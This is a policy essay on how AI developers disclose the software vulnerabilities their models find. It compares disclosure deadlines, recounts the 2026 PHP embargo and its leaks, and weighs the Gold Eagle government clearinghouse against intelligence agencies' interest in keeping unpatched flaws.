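OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows the company, in certain circumstances, to share a flaw with third parties without the maintainer's consent, "in addition to, or instead of, the vendor or open source maintainer". Its examples are CISA, national computer emergency response teams and other bodies, in the United States or abroad, whose job is to receive and pass on such information. That description fits a civilian clearinghouse much better than the NSA. But these are only examples, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy, so a maintainer can't rule out that a government will hear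 of a flaw first.

Anthropic's policy has no such clause. Its deadlines start only when the company sends a report. Anthropic aims to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb", which is considerate, but a confirmed flaw has no deadline until it is reported. Nothing in the policy prevents the company from showing the flaw to a government agency before telling the maintainer.

None of the rules in the table forbids a company from using an unpatched flaw itself, for example to test how well its next model attacks real software. OpenAI's staff check whether the company's own systems use the affected product and alert the relevant teams, which gives OpenAI a small head start in protecting itself. Each company could fix this by adding one sentence to its rules, promising not to use an unpatched flaw, or let anyone else use it, except to confirm and repair it.

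The disagreement over deadlines reflects different worries. Google adopted strict ones because vendors used to leave flaws unfixed for months. The strictness had a drawback. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes how Google quarrelled with Microsoft in 2015, when it published a Windows flaw on schedule although Microsoft's patch was only days away. Google added the 14-day extension soon afterwards. OpenAI argued in June 2025 that its models would find more complex bugs, which might need more time to fix properly. Anthropic has chosen shorter deadlines with a long list of exceptions.

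A published deadline also means little if the company lets it pass. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its dashboard, the security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic had published none of the ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit. There may have been good reasons in each case, but without a public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic extended the deadline or neglected it.

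In its 2025 announcement, Google promised to publish a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, on a trial basis. Each notice lists the vendor or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date on which the 90 days run out, but no technical details. Google wanted to give early warning of a possible fix to companies that build other people's code into their own products, because they often ship a fix long after the original maintainer has written it. The notices also make it hard for Google to keep quiet about a reported flaw, or for a vendor to ignore one. The trial includes Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built to find flaws.

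### Ten weeks of secrecy over PHP

A case in autumn 2026 was a hard test of these ideas. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. Researchers found two flaws in how PHP manages memory and handles errors, in code that nearly every visit to a PHP website uses. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could make PHP leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common kind of server, a stranger could use this flaw to run commands without a password, before any of the website's own code had started. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request might misuse.

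The maintainers had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024, when a developer noticed them while fixing a problem from an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew then how to turn the bug into an attack. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash servers or forcing changes on many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this a structural failure.

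On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported an attack that worked unconditionally, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz sent a report on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further methods of attack on 18 September. OpenAI's post of 21 October, *Patch the Planet*, credits Calif with finding one of two flaws using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz with independently finding both. Calif itself credited another researcher with the original discovery and the exploit, as Greig (2026) noted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

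After the first report in August, everyone working on security at the foundation made the repair their top priority. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while OpenAI, by its own account, led the wider coalition for two months. Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the public announcement. Distributors, which package PHP for their own users, received the patch in advance so that those users could update immediately. OpenAI and its partners also brought in governments before telling the public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) lists CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and partners abroad.

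OpenAI has since turned this experience into a five-stage plan. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. Organisations that protect others then get time to prepare. For example, a distributor might adapt the patch to older releases, and a security company might write firewall rules that block malicious requests. Governments learn of the flaw third. The maintainers then tell more distributors and operators, and everyone helps with installation once the patch is out. The maintainers have the final say on who gets early notice. The plan gives governments a narrower role than OpenAI's 2025 policy allows, and the company should rewrite the policy to match.

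The embargo lasted ten weeks, from 11 August to 20 October. Two days before the planned release, a user of the forum Hacker News cited a "reliable source" in a post about a coming announcement of two severe PHP flaws, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later said they had not known of any restrictions. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. Early on 21 October a distributor, Chainguard, released software containing the fix while everyone else was still waiting, which allowed attackers to find the flaw by taking the fix apart.

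Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejected those reports. The foundation had watched several supposed exploits spread on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, about three days before the rumours began. If Amazon read its records correctly, someone was trying to use a flaw while the embargo still seemed intact. They could have learned of it from a leak or found it themselves.

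The PHP project moved its release forward by a day, to 21 October. Before the release, CERT-EU, the team that protects EU institutions, issued an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). It contained no technical details, but recommended that organisations unable to patch immediately consider disconnecting their public PHP applications from the internet until a fix was available. Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites offline. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considered the effort in some ways a model of cooperation that broke down at the end.

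The case supports the worry about extra recipients. The known failures involved the finder, a distributor and an unnamed source, and no leak in these accounts was traced to a government. This is a reason to limit how many parties know, rather than to fear governments in particular. But telling only the maintainer would also have failed PHP's users, because distributors and firewall companies would have started work only on the day attackers heard the news. The best compromise is probably to tell most partners once the patch works and the flaw needs to stay secret for only a few more days.

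A short deadline would also have been difficult for PHP. Under Anthropic's coming 30-day limit, a flaw reported on 11 August would become public on 10 September, or on 24 September with the extension, almost four weeks before the patch was ready. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to use its exception for unusually complex repairs. OpenAI's flexibility worked better because the maintainers were working through weekends, but it would have worked badly in 2024, when a firm date might have forced the security team to choose a fix.

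Under Google's rule, the public would have known by about 18 August that someone had reported a flaw in PHP, nine weeks before there was a patch. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) accepts that a project may announce the date of a coming security release, but warns that vague teasers "invite people to go looking". Google's notices contain little more than a name and some dates, and attackers already know that PHP is worth searching for flaws. A notice about an obscure library could help them much more. Google's practice is therefore safest for software that people already attack constantly, and an AI developer that copied it could choose to delay notices for everything else.

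### Partners who hear early

The PHP case also shows a weakness in the argument from neutrality. Cloudflare and the distributors learned of the flaw before ordinary website owners did, and Glasswing's partners had early access to the model that finds such flaws. A critic could fairly ask why a large American company deserves a head start if a government doesn't.

Whether to tell someone other than the maintainer about a flaw depends partly on what they would do with the information. A firewall company that blocks an attack protects customers who have never heard of the flaw, and it has no reason to want the flaw left unfixed, whereas an intelligence agency may have one. The maintainer's consent matters too, because a maintainer can refuse a recipient it distrusts, but not if the developer has already told an agency.

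These answers don't help a company that the developer has left out. Tech Brew relayed an Anthropic spokeswoman's statement that Glasswing's original secrecy terms came from the partners. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that regulators had privately objected to a closed circle that excluded most financial supervisors. Users are also far from equally treated when their protection depends on a subscription. OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, noted that companies now control access to the strongest models through vetting, and to some fixes through subscription or membership.

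In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, four Comcast employees argue that individual developers should not decide alone who gets early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. No developer knows all the software that power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on, so a private list will leave gaps. Companies that are left out can't tell whether they were considered low-risk or lacked connections, and they may lose customers to a favoured rival. The four propose a public framework that would keep the flaws themselves secret but settle who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access expands, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the rules.

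Their precedent is coordinated disclosure. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately and vendors sometimes denied them. Coordinating centres, beginning with one at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, gradually turned good habits into shared norms and then international standards. The authors believe that predictable rules made repairs faster, but give no measurements. Their employer would benefit from a rule that favours operators of critical infrastructure.

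The proposal is about access to models, but the same questions apply to early notice of a flaw. OpenAI's plan already answers some of them. Its criteria are whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret, and OpenAI would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. Chainguard's early release shows why Aspen Digital also calls for penalties to be set in advance. Once the patch is out, a developer could also publish a list of who knew about the flaw and from what date, so that excluded companies could check whether the developer had followed its criteria.

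Aspen Digital's version is less neutral than it appears. Aspen Digital suggests American bodies as possible conveners, makes national security one test of eligibility, and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. A maintainer outside the United States might not find that much fairer than a private list. Public rules will protect trust abroad only if foreign organisations can qualify under them.

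### Maintainers who cannot respond

Telling the maintainer first achieves little if the maintainer can't act. PHP's security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between 1 July and mid-October, and published 15 real flaws. According to OpenUK, GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, made more than 6,000 decisions about security advisories a month in the spring and still received more than it could review. Even welcome help adds to maintainers' work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers found hundreds of bugs in the programme's first week and filed 51 issues and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects.

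Sending the flaw elsewhere first would rarely solve this. Only a few developers understood PHP's memory management well enough to repair it, and no government agency could have replaced them at short notice. Money and people made more difference. The foundation hired a developer in July to help with security reports and another in September, and it doubts that several people could have worked on the flaws full time without its funding. A better report also helped, because the maintainers had known of the underlying bug since 2024 but treated it as urgent only when Calif showed them a working attack.

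A developer can do more of the maintainer's work before it sends anything. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), the June post that launched the programme, OpenAI promised that security engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, but it exempts flaws that attackers are already using. The developer should also send the most dangerous findings first, so that a slow pace delays only the minor ones.

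Some software has no working maintainer. The volunteers may have moved on, or the vendor may have gone out of business, so nobody reads a private report. Anthropic would then turn to an outside coordinator, and OpenAI's policy allows it to go elsewhere when contacting the maintainer would be futile. A coordinator is a better first recipient in such cases if it has the authority to warn users or the means to find someone who can write a patch.

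## The case for sending findings to a government clearinghouse

When a software maintainer can't be found, a coordinator is the natural place to report a flaw. Supporters of a government clearinghouse want AI developers to report many more flaws to it, including those in software with capable maintainers, because a government can do some things that a maintainer can't.

A clearinghouse that received everyone's findings could merge duplicate reports into one case. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same PHP flaw within two weeks, and the security team had to read every report. The clearinghouse would also learn when more than one team had found the same flaw in a short time, which suggests that attackers might find it too.

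A government may also know better than the maintainer where a flaw is dangerous. The two volunteers who maintain the compression library can judge how bad the bug is in their own code, but they don't know which banks and water plants use the library, or which of those a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into.

Those banks and water plants may not know that they run the library either. In 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool that many companies had built into their products without documenting it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA, private companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software. A maintainer can't warn users it doesn't know about, but a government can reach many of them through regulators and industry groups. Bob Costello, a former chief information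 officer of CISA, expects towns and other small operators to gain most because they lack the resources to find flaws themselves, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Governments can also press a slow vendor to fix a flaw. They buy a lot of software and can order their own agencies to stop using a product. A vendor will find a public warning from CISA harder to ignore than an email from a researcher.

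Few of these benefits require telling the government first. Merging duplicates, though, works best if the clearinghouse sees reports before the maintainer has to read them. The clearinghouse can rank flaws and prepare warnings from a copy sent the same day the maintainer gets the report, and it has no reason to press a vendor until the vendor has had a chance to act.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Supporters of early notice to governments often cite a dispute from 2018. In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors. To save time, these processors run instructions early when they predict a program will need them. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. A malicious program could measure those traces to work out data it had no right to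 read, such as passwords.

The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January, after outsiders began to guess the secret from changes to Linux. American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed them because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. Google said it had left the decision about telling them to the chip companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given early notice to some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. At a Senate hearing in July, senators complained that Chinese firms had known before the US government did.

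The secrecy also caused a practical problem. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University's US government-funded Software Engineering Institute, had received no advance notice either. It first advised replacing the affected processors, which would have meant replacing most of the world's computers, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

Officials had good reason to complain, but the case doesn't support telling a government before the maintainer. The chip companies had known for seven months, and a confidential warning in December would have given CISA's predecessor and CERT/CC time to prepare accurate advice. But telling the NSA in June 2017 would have given a spy agency half a year to exploit a flaw in nearly every computer. A maintainer in Shenzhen or Berlin could also object as strongly as the senators did if an American AI company told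 Washington first.

### Gold Eagle

The American clearinghouse for flaws found by AI began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to set it up with any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part. Its first task is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, so that participants don't all search the same code. It must also find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs matter most, and help distribute patches.

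The Treasury secretary had to consult the national cyber director, who advises the president; the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director; and the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), acting through the NSA's director. The NSA was therefore involved from the start, although the launch announcement from the White House (2026) mentions only its parent department.

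That announcement came on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. Treasury manages it, possibly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. CISA handles disclosure. In August, CISA and Treasury released the software that sorts incoming reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The White House said the whole effort uses the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests that it received no new money.

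AI developers don't have to submit findings to the clearinghouse, vendors don't have to write patches, and private companies don't have to install them. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but its directives generally don't bind anyone else. The administration has not named the participating companies, but Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Anthropic had said it would join. Officials told reporters that the clearinghouse would use Mythos to look for flaws.

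### What happens to a report

Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately. CERT/CC had built VINCE, and CISA was using it, before the order was issued, although White House officials presented it as a new platform.

Anyone may submit a report through the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, giving the product and version, a technical description, the access an attacker would need and, if possible, a demonstration. The sender can use a pseudonym. One form can cover several flaws only if they affect the same product, so the process suits a researcher with one discovery much better than an AI company with thousands.

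Gold Eagle's software is meant to handle that larger flow. It takes in reports in bulk, checks whether they describe real flaws and merges duplicates. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive in August that automation and AI would then rank the reports and deliver them to CERT/CC, which could open a disclosure case.

People do most of the work after that. Kendall Bean, who leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that handles such cases for CISA, described the process in May in *Insights into the CVD Process* (2026). An analyst first checks public databases and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, then opens a case and puts the finder in touch with the vendor. Under Gold Eagle, engineers from government and industry are also supposed to help choose and write the most urgent fixes. At the launch, officials were still building a system to send findings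 to other affected parties without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The public description leaves out much that a developer would want to know before submitting anything. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown two weeks after the launch, lists open questions that include which operators can see the findings, whether everyone receives the same ones, and how long they stay inside the programme. The firm also asked whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw the programme had found. CISA's guidance in August explained how reports are sorted but, as far as published accounts of it show, did not answer these questions.

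CISA planned to launch VINCE-NT, a successor to the VINCE reporting system, on 17 September, and to require it from 17 November for any report that the sender wants CISA to act on. VINCE would stay open for reports to CERT/CC. At the end of November, CERT/CC's form still described the new platform as "launching soon", so the timetable may have slipped. CISA's notice of the change does not mention Gold Eagle.

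### Results so far

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. By early December, neither Gold Eagle nor CISA appeared to have published how many reports had arrived, how many were real or new, or how many had led to a patch. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, had urged the government in July to measure repair times before the programme started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped.

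Gold Eagle may have to keep some of its work secret, since a clearinghouse can't disclose a flaw that is still under embargo. But it could publish a monthly total without revealing anything to attackers. It has published no figures in almost five months, which suggests that it is still small or that nobody is measuring its work.

CISA has been narrowing its work and losing experienced staff. In September it stopped publishing weekly summaries of new vulnerabilities to concentrate on showing companies which ones mattered (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped run the agency's work on software flaws for nearly six years, announced her departure in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). A change of staff proves little by itself, but disclosure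 depends heavily on vendors and researchers knowing whom to trust.

### Could an intelligence agency use a submitted flaw?

No public rule written for Gold Eagle forbids an intelligence agency from using a submitted flaw before the maintainer patches it. The order gives the NSA's director a role in forming the clearinghouse but doesn't limit what the NSA may do with the reports. It does call for restrictions on use in a separate clause about giving the government early access to AI models. The order also preserves every agency's existing legal powers, which for the NSA include foreign spying.

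No public rule specifically requires Gold Eagle's reports to go through the VEP. The VEP's general charter seems to cover them, but only until CISA or CERT/CC contacts the vendor. An agency could then use the flaw until a patch arrived, without asking the other departments, because the VEP governs whether the government tells the vendor about a flaw, not what agencies do with it while the vendor works on a patch.

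The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a legal limit on how the government uses the findings. Agencies may use what companies share under the act, including information about software vulnerabilities, only for listed purposes. These are chiefly to protect computer systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, prevent death or serious physical or economic harm, and prosecute certain crimes. The act also protects companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory penalties. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act.

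The act's list of permitted uses does not include general foreign intelligence, so on a plain reading the NSA could not use an unpatched flaw that a company had shared under the act to read a foreign ministry's email. But an agency might argue that breaking into a hostile hacking group's servers protects American systems, and the act expressly preserves the military's power to respond to foreign cyberattacks. The limits also apply only to information shared under the act's terms, and a hurried report through a web form might not clearly qualify. The company would be unlikely to find out if an agency broke the rule.

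The act may not last. It lapsed briefly in 2025, and Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said some organisations stopped sharing until its protections returned (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the act lapses, its limits will cover only what companies shared before then.

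If Anthropic had sent Gold Eagle a copy of every report it made to maintainers, the clearinghouse would have held details of almost 4,500 flaws with no known patch by 2 November, according to the company's figures. Many would be too minor for spying, and maintainers may have quietly fixed or rejected others. Even so, Healey estimated in 2016 that the whole government held only dozens of zero-days. Agencies with access to such a collection would have much less reason to argue for keeping a particular flaw secret, because new ones would arrive every week.

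No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a Gold Eagle report in this way, and the agency has less need to because it has strong models of its own. A foreign maintainer, however, can judge only by the rules and past conduct. After the NSA published its 91% disclosure figure in 2015, a former White House official said it was reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of the flaws it disclosed to gather intelligence, Lincoln Daily News reported.

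The administration could remove much of the doubt by publishing a page of rules. It could allow only staff who work on defence to open a report, ban any use other than repair and protection, and have an inspector check who had opened which reports. It could also promise to tell the maintainer within two days. Until it does, a developer can protect itself by writing to the maintainer first and stating on each report that it is sharing the information under the 2015 act.

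### The critics and the replies

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were doing a great job and the government had no need to step in. He also pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the task of warning people about flaws. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026) cites the statute that already authorised the agency to coordinate disclosure with industry. The administration had since cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships, and Stamos wanted the administration to rebuild them instead of creating something new.

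CISA replies that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the programme supplements private efforts without replacing them. This answers the worry about duplication fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Treasury is in charge. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that disclosure depends on trust, which CERT/CC and CISA had built over decades, and that Treasury had neither the relationships nor the mission.

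Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute's answer is automation. Software can sort reports, but an analyst may still have to find the right person at a vendor and persuade them to act. Suppose Anthropic sent the clearinghouse the 200 reports a week that it now sends to maintainers, and analysts could clear 150. The queue would grow by 50 a week and reach 1,300 after six months, by which time a new report would wait almost nine weeks. The 150 is invented, but the example shows the danger of telling only the clearinghouse. A maintainer who also has the report can start work while the analysts catch up.

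The critics disagree about the value of checking reports. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a clearinghouse could help overwhelmed maintainers by removing false and duplicate reports. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated, because companies had become much better at filtering what their models produce. Both are probably right, but about different senders. Outside reviewers confirmed nearly all of the Anthropic findings they examined, whereas PHP's team had to work through many useless reports. A clearinghouse would add little by rechecking a careful AI company's findings, and much more by screening reports from people with a chatbot and no expertise.

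Moussouris noted that Gold Eagle can divide up scanning only among its own participants, while researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like. She also doubts that a central body can rank repairs, since a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to install patches in a different order. That is a good objection to giving every operator the same list, but a weaker one to advising maintainers, who must fix flaws in one order for all their users anyway and usually know little about where their software runs.

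Moussouris has also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers. Lorenc expects few finders to think of Gold Eagle first, though he thinks it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination. He has a competing interest because Chainguard runs its own coordination project, but his description fits the PHP case, in which CISA had only a supporting role.

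### Coordinators outside the government

CERT/CC shows that coordination doesn't require a government agency. It has connected researchers with vendors since 1988, and it is most useful when many vendors share a flaw or when a vendor won't answer. Its normal policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline lets it put some pressure on slow vendors without legal authority, and limits how long anyone who learns of a flaw through CERT/CC can exploit it in secret.

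Like CISA, CERT/CC has no intelligence mission, but it isn't wholly independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, and CERT/CC's reporting form carries the words "Sponsored by CISA". A maintainer who distrusts the federal government may therefore see little difference between CISA and CERT/CC. If VINCE-NT works as planned, though, a developer will at least be able to choose which of them manages a case.

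Private companies and foundations set up three more projects in the weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. The table draws on accounts by Luta Security and Cybersecurity Dive, and Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the Californian programme.

| Body | Who runs it | What it does | Main drawback for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | Sorts reports from any source and coordinates repairs | No published limits on intelligence use |
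| CERT/CC | Carnegie Mellon University | Connects finders and vendors; publishes after 45 days | Few analysts; federal money |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates disclosure for open-source software | Does not cover most commercial software |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Organises findings about open-source software | Its operator sells patched software |
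| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes | Protection may depend on being a customer |
| AI Cyber Defense Program | State of California | Looks for flaws and handles attacks in state systems and critical infrastructure | Serves one state |

For an open-source flaw that affects many projects, Akrites looks like the best of these, because the Linux Foundation already works with the people who would write the patches. But Akrites's supporters include AI developers, so it can't easily judge those developers' behavior neutrally. Athena's problem is that Chainguard, which released the PHP fix early, sells protected software and so has a commercial reason to move before others. Private coordinators need written rules about early access as much as governments do.

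Wiley also lists the Open Secure AI Alliance, which offers AI tools for finding flaws and managing patches, and software vendors that now use AI to search their own code. None of these is a clearinghouse, but a vendor that finds its own flaws does not have to wait for a clearinghouse to report them. New York's financial regulator has told the firms it supervises to review whether they find and repair flaws quickly enough, though it has not proposed a programme like California's. Such reviews address a weakness that no clearinghouse can fix on its own, because a warning helps only an operator with the staff to act on it.

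## The case for letting intelligence agencies keep some flaws

Many people who have worked in signals intelligence would say that the NSA should sometimes use a reported flaw before anyone fixes it, a possibility that worries critics of Gold Eagle. A spy agency can't read a hostile government's email without some way into that government's computers, and an unpatched flaw is often the safest way in. On this view, an AI company that reports every flaw it finds may be closing off sources of intelligence it doesn't know about.

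### What a flaw is worth to a spy agency

Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016) that the process was a public relations exercise that harmed American spying.

Aitel and Tait mainly argue that the alternatives to hacking are worse. To intercept messages inside a foreign country, agencies once had to send people, who risked their lives for fragments of information. Hacking yields more and puts nobody in danger. If agencies can no longer use software flaws, Aitel and Tait expect them to turn to riskier methods, or to mass collection that includes the messages of innocent people. Police have a similar problem with locked phones and with Tor, software that hides where its users are.

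To use a flaw, an agency has to turn it into an exploit that reliably gets past modern defences, and then install an implant, which is spy software that stays on the target's machine. Aitel and Tait estimated that putting a new flaw to full use takes about two years. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) treats a flaw's value as the expected payoff of lasting access for a particular buyer, minus the costs of finding the flaw, combining it with others, keeping the exploit working and risking exposure, and what the buyer loses as the flaw ages or someone else finds it. The flaw in the compression library could therefore be worth a great deal to the NSA if a foreign ministry's mail server runs the library, and almost nothing if the agency already has another way in.

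Michael Daniel's 2014 questions allowed for a compromise, in which an agency uses a flaw briefly and then discloses it. Aitel and Tait thought this was a terrible idea. A careful target may record all its network traffic. Once a patch reveals how the flaw works, the target can search the recording for signs of an attack and find the agency's implants. The agency might not learn which machines it had lost access to until much later.

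An AI company's report can do the same damage. If the NSA had been using the flaw in the compression library since 2024 and the company's report led to a patch in 2027, foreign investigators would search their old recordings for attacks that used the flaw.

Aitel and Tait's other arguments apply less well to an AI company. They complained that taxpayers pay to find or buy flaws and rich software companies get the benefit, but Anthropic pays for its own searches. They also doubted that disclosing flaws one at a time made software much safer, but conceded that the argument for disclosure would be stronger if the NSA gave vendors hundreds at once. Anthropic has reported more than 5,000, so by their own test, disclosure on that scale does far more for security than the VEP did.

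### Rivals keep theirs

Aitel and Tait also stressed that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea would never limit themselves in this way, so any American restriction would be a one-sided handicap. China even makes companies report flaws to the state. After the WannaCry and Petya attacks, which relied partly on tools allegedly built by the NSA, former NSA deputy director Rick Ledgett argued in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) that releasing every flaw would be dangerous and would not secure networks. Schneier, in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, answered that Ledgett had shown only that security involves more than finding and disclosing flaws, which hardly anyone disputes.

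Patching a flaw also takes it away from any rivals that have it. In 2016 Aitel and Tait saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies held the same flaws as American ones, but they were writing about small collections built by human experts. According to an essay on Mythos in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, such models are likely to uncover flaws that several states have been using for years. Those states' sources would then "go dark" together, and each service would rush to find new ones with its own AI.

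The public doesn't know enough about either side's operations to say which would lose more. According to Aitel and Tait, the United States uses hacking to collect intelligence more than any other country does, so it has more access to lose. But it also has more computers to protect.

Announcing a large search for flaws could itself cause harm. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a question posted to an online forum after the announcement of Mythos, raises the possibility that holders of zero-days will use them before they are patched. If they do, the most dangerous period runs from the day a company announces the search until users install the patches, which is a reason to report and repair flaws quickly once a search has begun.

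### Nobody but us

Intelligence officials use a test called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", to identify flaws they think they can safely keep. A flaw passes if they judge that only their own side can find or use it. According to the Benton Institute's *Why everyone is left less secure when the NSA doesn’t help*, former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2013 that the agency was not always ethically or legally obliged to help fix a flaw, and could leave it open for spying if it thought nobody else could exploit it. His example was a weakness in encryption that took acres of supercomputers to exploit.

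In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Ben Buchanan writes that NOBUS ("nobody but us") has been the American approach for several decades, though often unspoken. It was easiest to apply when rivals used different equipment. An American team that broke a Soviet cipher machine could read Soviet secrets without exposing American ones. Now governments around the world run the same operating systems, and terrorists use the same phones as everyone else.

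A flaw in software that rivals also use can still be NOBUS ("nobody but us") if exploiting it takes something they lack, such as a secret key, access to a particular cable, enormous computing power or rare skill. AI models now supply much of that skill. A flaw that a commercial model found in public code is therefore unlikely to qualify, because a rival with a similar model can run the same search.

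A case that became public in December 2026 comes closer to Hayden's example. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It's unclear whether all three paused. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

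At the start of December the NSA published a warning about the weaknesses and detailed guidance on moving to newer encryption. An agency that cared only about spying might have kept quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic said afterwards that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

This is good evidence that the NSA will sometimes act for the defence when an AI company tells it about a weakness first, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary software flaws. A piece of mathematics has no maintainer who can issue a patch, so the companies were not bypassing anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had also found weaknesses independently of each other, which made it hard for the NSA to believe that nobody else would. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency used the findings during the months of secrecy.

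### Hacking suspects instead of weakening encryption

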